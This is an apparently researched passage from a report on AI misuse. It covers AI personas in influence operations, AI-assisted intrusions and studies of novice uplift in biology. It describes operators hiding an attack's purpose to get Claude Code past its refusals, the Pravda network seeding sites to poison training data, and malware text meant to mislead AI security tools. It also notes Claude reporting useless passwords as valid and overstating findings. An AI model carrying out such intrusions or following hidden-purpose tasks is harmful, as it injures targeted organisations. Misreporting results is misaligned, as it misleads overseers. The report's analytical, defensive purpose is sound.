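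OpenAI found that, across the campaigns, planting stories in established media reached more people than posting from fake accounts. Both operations reached their audience through someone else, such as an editor, a school or a politician. The high ratings reflect how far the material travelled, so they don't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

### AI in campaign advertising

Candidates and their supporters used far more AI-made material in the 2026 American midterms than foreign governments are known to have used. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) put the number at 220 by mid-October, with spending of at least $137 million. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent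 $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported total spending more than 3,000 times that of 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI videos carried no notice that they contained AI material. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the gaps in disclosure to inconsistent state laws.

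These figures do not measure disinformation, because an ad can use AI in place of stock footage without making false claims. A prominent AI label does not guarantee that an ad is truthful either. Campaign ads also mostly support a candidate openly, whereas influence operations hide who is behind them. Political advertising and disinformation do overlap, and Rogelberg also described deepfakes, including one of a Senate candidate in Texas delivering a fabricated monologue. In another study, *Generative Propaganda*, influencers and political consultants in India said they wanted to persuade people more than deceive them. They often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

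Spending in October averaged more than $600,000 per ad. Campaigns therefore still pay heavily to get people to watch a video, even if they can now make one cheaply.

### AI personas and the limits of attention

The operations described so far had people in charge and used AI as an assistant. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of more automated operations run through malicious swarms, which they define as groups of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories, vary their wording while pursuing a common goal, adapt to people's responses and need little supervision. One operator might run thousands of these personas.

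On this view, much of the danger comes from fake consensus. People take cues from what others seem to believe, so a crowd of apparently independent voices could sway them even if none argued especially well. The personas could also like one another's posts to gain visibility, harass critics until they withdrew from public life, and vary their behavior enough to evade detectors that look for copied messages. Schroeder and colleagues present these as predictions that depend heavily on platforms' design and incentives.

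Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that demand and distribution limit the effect of AI-generated disinformation, because more or better false stories change little if few people want or see them. The Russian operation of 2016 supports their argument. It reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, but on Twitter 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

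Reach can outweigh persuasive skill. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an operation gets 1,000 people into conversations that move each of them by 13 points, and plants an article that moves each reader by half a point. The article has the larger total effect once more than 26,000 people read it. In the 2026 experiments, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and the participants were paid. Few people would spend that long on a stranger's political arguments without being paid.

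Schroeder and colleagues reply that human staff made the 2016 operation slow and expensive, and that it also aimed to spread distrust, which studies of opinion and turnout would miss. The dispute is therefore about whether AI personas can attract the attention that human-run fake accounts could not. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they haven't yet. The Iranian operation's comments drew little response, and most posts in a China-linked campaign that OpenAI rated 1 got little or no engagement.

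That evidence is incomplete because OpenAI sees only operations that use its own models, and it reports only those it catches. A network of personas running on a downloaded model would not appear in any AI company's records, and platforms would find a good one hard to recognise. The known failures may therefore come disproportionately from careless operators.

Attention may also become less of an obstacle as people get used to talking with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Many chatbot users already ask about politics. Earlier research found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, so labels may not put these users off.

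Propagandists may also try to reach those users through the chatbots. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few humans visit. Schroeder and colleagues think the network mainly targets the software that gathers training data for AI models. If the tactic works, chatbots could repeat its false stories when answering people's questions, and the network would not need to attract readers to its websites.

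## How much does AI help people write malware and break into computers?

AI helps competent attackers work faster and attack more organisations at once. By December 2026, British and American agencies had reported real intrusions in which AI agents carried out much of the attack. People still chose the targets, and the agents mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. There is much less evidence that AI turns beginners into capable intruders.

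Malware is software that spies on, damages or takes control of a computer. Writing it is only one part of breaking into a computer, so a model that writes good code may still be little help with the rest.

### The stages of an intrusion

A break-in usually happens in stages, and someone may notice it at any of them. The intruder first chooses a target and learns which of its computers can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. The intruder then gets in, perhaps by tricking an employee, using a stolen password or exploiting a flaw. The first computer rarely holds what the intruder wants, so the intruder collects more passwords and moves through the network before stealing files, locking them for ransom or doing damage.

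Attackers have used AI at all of these stages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how state-backed groups used Google's Gemini models. North Korean hackers researched cryptocurrency wallets and wrote bait messages, some of them in Spanish. A suspected China-linked group asked for help with everything from studying targets to extracting data, including on cloud systems it did not know well. An Iranian group that had relied on public hacking tools used Gemini for research as it began to write its own malware.

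Most of this resembles the help that any programmer or office worker gets from a chatbot. Google saw the China-linked group's use of AI more as a productivity gain than as a new ability. Three months later, an update from Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), again reported productivity gains in studying targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

When the Iranian group asked Gemini for help, it shared a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the campaign. The group would not have exposed itself this way if it had run a model on its own machines.

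### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Attackers mostly use AI to prepare attacks, but in 2025 Google also found malware that queried a language model during an attack. Google's November report lists five kinds of malware with AI features. Three had appeared in real operations, and two were experimental. One of the three carried text that might mislead AI-based security software, but did not query a model.

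The clearest case is PromptSteal, malware that the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. It posed as an image generator while it queried an open-weight model on a public hosting service. It requested commands to gather information about the computer and copy documents, then ran whatever the model returned. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. But the commands were simple enough that the programmers could have written them into the malware beforehand. Newly generated commands may be harder for antivirus software to recognise, but malware that depends on a hosted model stops working if the host blocks its access.

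The developers of PromptFlux, one of the experimental programs, wanted Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version was meant to request a rewrite every hour. The developers had disabled the self-updating function in the code that Google examined, and Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the malware could not yet compromise a computer or network. Malware that changes its own appearance existed decades before language models.

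Criminals can buy AI tools too. Google tracked adverts for them on English- and Russian-language forums, where sellers offered subscriptions and sometimes free versions with advertising. Sellers claimed that almost every notable tool could help with phishing. The adverts are good evidence of demand but weak evidence that the tools work, since sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

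Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was the first detailed public account of a largely automated campaign. It appeared two months after the attacks. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The targets were about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

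The operators built a system that divided each intrusion into small tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude.

| Stage | What Claude did | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Studying targets | Mapped computers and services on several networks at once | Gave general direction |
| Getting in | Looked for flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to a real attack |
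| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what they opened | Approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched, sorted and summarised what it found | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed the access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operators spent five to twenty minutes on review. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the operators hid its purpose. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

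Security specialists outside Anthropic questioned how autonomous the campaign had been. The report named no victims and included no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own records, so outsiders could not check much of it. Anthropic also has a reason to present AI as powerful, because it sells the model and recommends AI for defence.

The 80% to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the activity, but the few minutes of human work included deciding whom to attack and what to steal. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and ordinary software had automated scanning and password-testing long before Claude, so some of the work Claude did would not have fallen to a person anyway. Anthropic inferred autonomy partly from the speed of the requests, which peaked at several per second. No person could send requests that fast, but a conventional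 script could.

Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to spend time checking its results. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign still went well beyond what the company had seen in June 2025, when an attacker used Claude but directed the intrusions much more closely. It also influenced how experts described the risk. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip pointed out that the International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025, but the February 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues discussed real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

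### From apprentice tasks to expert tasks

Tests give a steadier measure of what models can do than reports of attacks, which depend on what investigators happen to find. AISI has run such tests since November 2023. Late that year, the best models completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need up to about a year's experience. By late 2025, the best models completed 50% on average. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience.

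Models can also complete longer tasks than before. In early 2023, they could complete cyber tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 they could complete tasks that would take an expert more than an hour. AISI estimated from this that the length of these tasks doubled about every eight months, and it described this doubling time as an upper bound. Its later estimate was 4.7 months.

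Attackers can improve their results without waiting for a new model. When AISI spent two weeks refining the tools and instructions around one leading model, the model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup also needed only 13% as many tokens to solve a quarter of the tasks. A capable criminal group could do the same, so a test with a simple setup may understate what the group could do.

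The model works alone in these tests, so they don't measure how much it helps a person. An expert may gain little from a model that solves apprentice-level tasks, while a beginner might gain a lot, but only if they can recognise which task needs solving and tell whether the model has solved it.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview overstated?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe.

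Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about two separate skills, finding a flaw and building an exploit for it.

On Epoch's cyber index, which is built from about 15 benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Testers disagreed about how far apart the two models were, partly because they had used two versions of Mythos Preview, and the earlier one was close to GPT-5.5. Newer and harder benchmarks also showed a difference between the models that several older ones could not, because those were nearly solved.

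The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview's release coincided with the rise, but so did a large increase in spending. Anthropic's programme for defenders offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had its own programme. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview.

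The widely used and heavily checked software curl was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools. But Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Epoch AI thought the practical gain might be that the model judges better which flaws are serious and raises fewer false alarms. A model that can build a working exploit can also confirm that the flaw is real, which leaves people with fewer doubtful reports to check.

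Early users of Anthropic's Mythos model disagreed somewhat about how much skill it required. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), one said that it found more than earlier models from less detailed instructions, which lowered the barrier to entry. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that people still had to direct such models and check their results. Both can be true, because someone may need less skill to get a useful answer but still need experience to use it in an attack.

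### Test ranges and defended networks

Exploits are only part of an intrusion, so testers also tried Mythos Preview on simulated networks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model did significantly better than its predecessors at multi-step attacks. In a news article for Digit, Quinn stressed that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

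Setting off an alarm has no consequences for a model on those undefended networks. In a company with a good security team, someone may respond to an alarm by disconnecting the infected computer, cancelling the stolen password or fixing the flaw. The intruder then has to start again with the defenders on alert. Most ranges also contain a route that the designers know will work, while an intruder in a real network may spend days looking for a route that does not exist.

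These differences matter less when nobody is monitoring the network. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation to rob can run an agent against hundreds and exploit any it breaks into. Success on an undefended test range therefore indicates the danger to neglected networks better than the danger to a well-run bank.

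### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of 2026, AI models improved faster than recorded attacks increased. On 22 September, Martin reported that software companies were releasing security fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still seen no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws by early November.

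Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The statements don't necessarily conflict. If existing attackers switch to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks can rise sharply while the total hardly changes. Investigations also take time, so the agency may have recognised in November attacks that had begun in September.

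The NCSC attributed the rise in AI-driven attacks largely to "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs take a goal from an operator, divide it into steps, use an AI model to run hacking tools and choose each next step based on the results. Security teams built many of them to test their own networks. Attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

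The warnings mention ARTEX more often than any other framework. Its developers released it openly in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The code-sharing site GitHub no longer carried the original after 8 October, but copies kept spreading. One count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Researchers and security teams ran some of these panels, so the count indicates how widely the tool spread but not how many attackers used it.

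In November, the FBI issued a first alert about ARTEX, which it said "significantly reduces the time required to chain attack techniques" (ABC News, *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions*, 2026). On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) widened the warning to the whole class of tools. The Trump administration requires the term "super intelligence" for AI, so the FBI was not claiming that attackers had a smarter kind of system. The warning described campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. The FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

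Earlier that week, CISA, the American agency that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks. Microsoft said Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX in attacks that exploited the software supplier ConnectWise to reach its customers. CrowdStrike, a security company, tied the tool to a campaign by another China-based group, Vapor Panda.

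| Who reported | What they counted | How firmly they established AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC | A "marked rise" since September, with no number | Fairly firmly: organisations in several sectors reported attacks with AI frameworks |
| CISA | "Numerous" incidents, without separating attempts from break-ins | Fairly firmly: the agency responded to the incidents and named the frameworks |
| FBI | Campaigns since at least October, with no number | Fairly firmly: it drew on its own investigations and reports from victims |
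| Microsoft | Sign-in attempts at more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts | Firmly: it identified the group and the tool |
| CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations targeted, with malware planted at nine | Firmly: it identified the group and the tool |

Counts of all breaches are weaker evidence of how much AI helps attackers, because a breach report may not record how the attacker got in. One flaw at a shared supplier could also produce hundreds of reports at once.

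The telecommunications company Verizon found that attackers first got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. The law firm Mishcon de Reya took this rise, together with AI-assisted attacks, as a sign of a broader and more capable threat. AI could well have contributed to the rise, but the percentages alone are not enough to separate its effect from that of a few widespread flaws.

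CrowdStrike's figures suggest that attackers can gain from automation even when most of their attempts fail. Vapor Panda planted malware at fewer than one in 20 of the organisations it targeted. That might be too few to justify months of work for a team that had to attack each one by hand, but automation reduces the effort spent on failures. Attackers also gain from speed. In several of the attacks that Microsoft described, Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to holding powerful cloud access in less than three hours, which leaves little time for a security team that checks its alerts once a day.

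The NCSC said that the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were not new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. CISA said that the frameworks made attacks faster and more numerous without changing the techniques. The agents make a lot of noise by trying many things in quick succession, so defenders who look for them can detect them fairly easily. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. Investigators also see a biased sample, because the noisiest attacks are the easiest to find and to recognise as AI-driven.

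### Novices, criminals and state teams

Judging by the public evidence, state teams have gained the most from AI. The 2025 espionage campaign, PromptSteal and the attacks by Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda all involved groups that investigators linked to a state or suspected of espionage. These groups already had people who could choose valuable targets, notice when a model was wrong and use what they stole. AI let the same people attack more organisations in less time.

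The public record probably exaggerates how far state teams lead criminal groups in using AI. Companies put a lot of effort into tracking government hackers and publish reports that name them. A small criminal group that uses a downloaded model to rob a local business may leave no sign that it used AI. Criminal groups may also gain more relative to where they started. AI saves time for the specialists a state team already employs, but it may give a criminal group skills it could not have hired.

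Ordinary criminals have begun to benefit. According to Martin, the FBI found that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX. The NCSC lists low running costs, thorough searching and quick learning from failure among the frameworks' advantages, and these matter a great deal to people who attack for profit. Most criminals only need to break into enough poorly defended networks, and AI makes those easier to find. In the formula from the first section, this raises the number of attempts more than the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

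The evidence that AI helps novices is mostly indirect. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought that the tools on criminal forums could help people with little skill or money, and Anthropic thought that less experienced groups could "potentially" mount large attacks like the one it had found. Mishcon de Reya advised companies that attackers they would once have dismissed as low risk might now be more dangerous. These predictions are reasonable because a free framework and a cheap model provide much of what a beginner lacks. But a beginner still has to set up the system, judge its results and avoid arrest, and the best-documented intrusions involved people who could already do all that.

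## How much does AI help novices with dangerous biology?

AI makes novices much better at answering biology questions and writing laboratory instructions. But in the one large trial held in a real laboratory, it did not significantly improve their chances of finishing the work. That trial used models from mid-2025. No laboratory trial of models from the second half of 2026 appears to have come out by early December, so the best evidence on practical help comes from models more than a year old.

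### How researchers measure the help

The cheapest method is a knowledge test, in which researchers give a model exam questions and compare its score with that of human experts. They can repeat the test for every new model. But a high score shows only that the model has the knowledge, because the test doesn't measure whether a novice could get that knowledge from the model and use it.

In a planning exercise, people with and without AI write plans for an attack in an invented scenario, and experts grade the plans. The exercise covers parts of an attack that a laboratory trial leaves out, but nobody can test the plans, so the grades are only the experts' opinions about what would work.

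In computer-based tasks, people work with the AI for hours and give answers that researchers can check. These tasks are a good measure of the biology done on a computer, but not of hands-on work.

Laboratory trials come closest to the real activity. Volunteers do practical work with harmless stand-ins, under safety supervision, and researchers test what the volunteers produce. But the organisers supply the room, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The trials also take so long that newer models are usually available before the results.

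In a sceptical review, Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues argued that judging with confidence whether a model raises biological risk requires a sound account of how it would do so and a robust way to test that account. Each of these methods tests only part of such an account.

### Planning exercises

In an early and much-cited exercise published in 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts' ratings of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time). Fifteen teams are too few to detect anything but a large effect, and the models dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 people at about the same time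 and, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which was not significant either.

Anthropic got a different result in 2025, when it tested how well novices could plan to acquire a biological weapon with Claude's help. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to protect Opus 4 more heavily. (LLM stands for large language model, and "in silico" means on a computer.) They also note that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants. In a group that small, one or two unusually able people can shift the average a lot.

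The largest planning study so far found no material uplift in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's test of a model before its release. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Of the 527 participants, 139 worked on a biological scenario. They had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. One group planned with an ordinary search engine and another with the model. A third planned without the model and then used it to revise their work. Experts scored each plan four to six times without knowing which plans involved AI.

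Amazon counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. No measure in biology met this standard, although experts gave 19% of the model-assisted biological plans an expert-level rating for the quality of the model's instruction. A standard this strict produces few false alarms but can miss a modest effect, so the model may have helped a little even where Amazon found "no material uplift". The radiological plans did meet the standard, but after Amazon changed the model and retested it, the uplift fell below the threshold.

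### Tests and tasks on a screen

AISI has compared models with people who hold PhDs or have equivalent experience. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models' scores were about 60% higher than the experts' 38%, which works out to about 61%.

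The models' lead over experts was larger on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on problems that included laboratory photographs. AISI used other AI models to grade the troubleshooting answers, and it says checking such graders is still a significant part of its work.

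AISI has also tested whether AI helps novices write instructions for a virology experiment. Participants without a scientific background used either a frontier model or the internet alone. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI has confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written instructions work. A competent person could therefore use them, but the novice who asked for them might not be able to.

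The most detailed study of this kind is by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without AI. People with AI could use several leading models from 2025 and compare their answers.

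Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with AI.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1% and experts 22.2%. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may have come from having more time. On the fourth task set, a test of molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI 25.3%.

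AI made no significant difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because all the participants had received the scientific paper behind the problem and did not have to search for it. If so, some of AI's help on the other sets came from finding the right literature. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

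On many of the tests, the models did better alone than novices did using them. Participants sometimes doubted a correct answer or failed to get the best answers the model could give. An evaluation that tests only the model can therefore overstate what a novice would achieve with it.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of novices doing practical work, run by the non-profit Active Site. The trial recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Between June and August 2025 they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

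The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no biology teaching. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents expected far more people to succeed than actually did, and they expected a clear advantage for the group with AI.

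| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Trial designers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people finished with AI and five finished without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

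Other measures suggest that AI gave some help. On one task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

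The trial's design could have biased the results in either direction. The ready-made laboratory made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. But participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

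### Why results on paper and at the bench differ

Participants in both studies used models from around mid-2025, so better models can't explain why AI helped so much more in the computer-based study. Part of the explanation is that scores in that study rose from a very low level. Even with AI, novices got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong under the study's strict scoring. Practical work requires a series of correct decisions, and one mistake can ruin all the later steps.

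Novices also have trouble recognising a mistake. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI who said they were 100% confident averaged only about 45%. An expert who gets a bad answer may see at once that it is wrong and ask a better question. Many tests of AI use questions that experts wrote in precise technical language, so they measure how a model responds to questions a novice might never ask.

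Some help is also hard to give in text. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

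Using AI more did not predict success on the one task for which Hong and colleagues could test this. By contrast, in AISI's own laboratory studies, novices with access to a model succeeded at hard tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. AISI has not published these studies or released the figures, and the link may exist because persistent people both ask more questions and finish more work.

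In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND researchers reported that the models themselves had caused many of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. For one task, the original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had made the right choices before the practical work began, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had made a final attempt that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

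The higher figure is a best case. The 29 people who started correctly were probably more careful than the others, some of whom might have failed in the lab even with a correct start. Still, the figure weakens the explanation that the advice was good and novices failed because they lacked lab skills. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They reasonably expect future trials to find more uplift, but they tested only the newer models' advice, not whether novices could carry it out.

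### Is hands-on skill still the barrier?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to write down and usually learn through practice. Those who think the need for it still holds novices back argue that a model can explain a technique but can't perform it. The model also has only the user's descriptions and photographs to work from, and a beginner may not notice the detail that matters. The trial gives this argument some support, since about 95% of the AI group failed to complete the core tasks despite having a fully equipped laboratory and weeks of practice.

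Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term “tacit knowledge” covers very different abilities. Expert judgement can take years to develop, but many people learn basic laboratory work in weeks or months. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter the iGEM competition in engineered biology each year. Jia and colleagues, who work at SecureBio, think biosecurity specialists rely too much on novices' inexperience to prevent harm, because causing harm may not always require expert judgement.

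Most of those students had teachers, whereas the trial's participants did not, so the number of people who learn basic skills in courses is weak evidence that one person could learn them alone and in secret. But the figures do matter for the research, because they show how many people already have some of the skills that novices lack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that people with some training may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial excluded these people, so its result is not evidence that AI would give them little help.

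AI challenges the hands-on argument most directly in troubleshooting. An experienced colleague helps largely by explaining why something failed, and models outscore experts on written questions of that kind. They may be less reliable with the messy results of a real experiment. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a test of 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw laboratory data, because earlier tests had relied on clean images chosen for scientific papers. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra had improved on an earlier model, but that models still fell short in some areas. The test has no human user, so it doesn't measure how well a novice would follow the advice.

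Automation could remove some of the manual work. Scientific American reported that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a model to a robot-run laboratory. The model designed experiments, received the results and planned the next round. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled laboratory robots and instruments, but people still designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each step had met its criteria.

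A Chinese system called AutoDNA turns requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. Turner (2026) argues in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that such laboratories require less skill from users because the expertise is built into the system. But people still had to build and configure AutoDNA, prepare its chemicals, restock it and deal with some equipment failures. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals, and its developers did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work. For now, this kind of automation mostly moves the need for skill from the person making the request to the people running the laboratory, who can also refuse the request.

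### Why companies added safeguards without proof

Several AI companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their newest models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and use them. It also requires them when the company has not yet determined that a model is far enough below that threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing before any of its models needed the protections because it expected that the next ones might.

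Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", not that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Such decisions show only that the company's tests could not rule out that AI can help amateurs build biological weapons, though people sometimes cite them as proof that it can.

The later laboratory trial shows how large the difference is between failing to rule out a danger and demonstrating it. Suppose a company had decided to act if AI doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks. The trial's result was compatible with both a doubling and no effect, so it neither ruled out a doubling nor demonstrated one.

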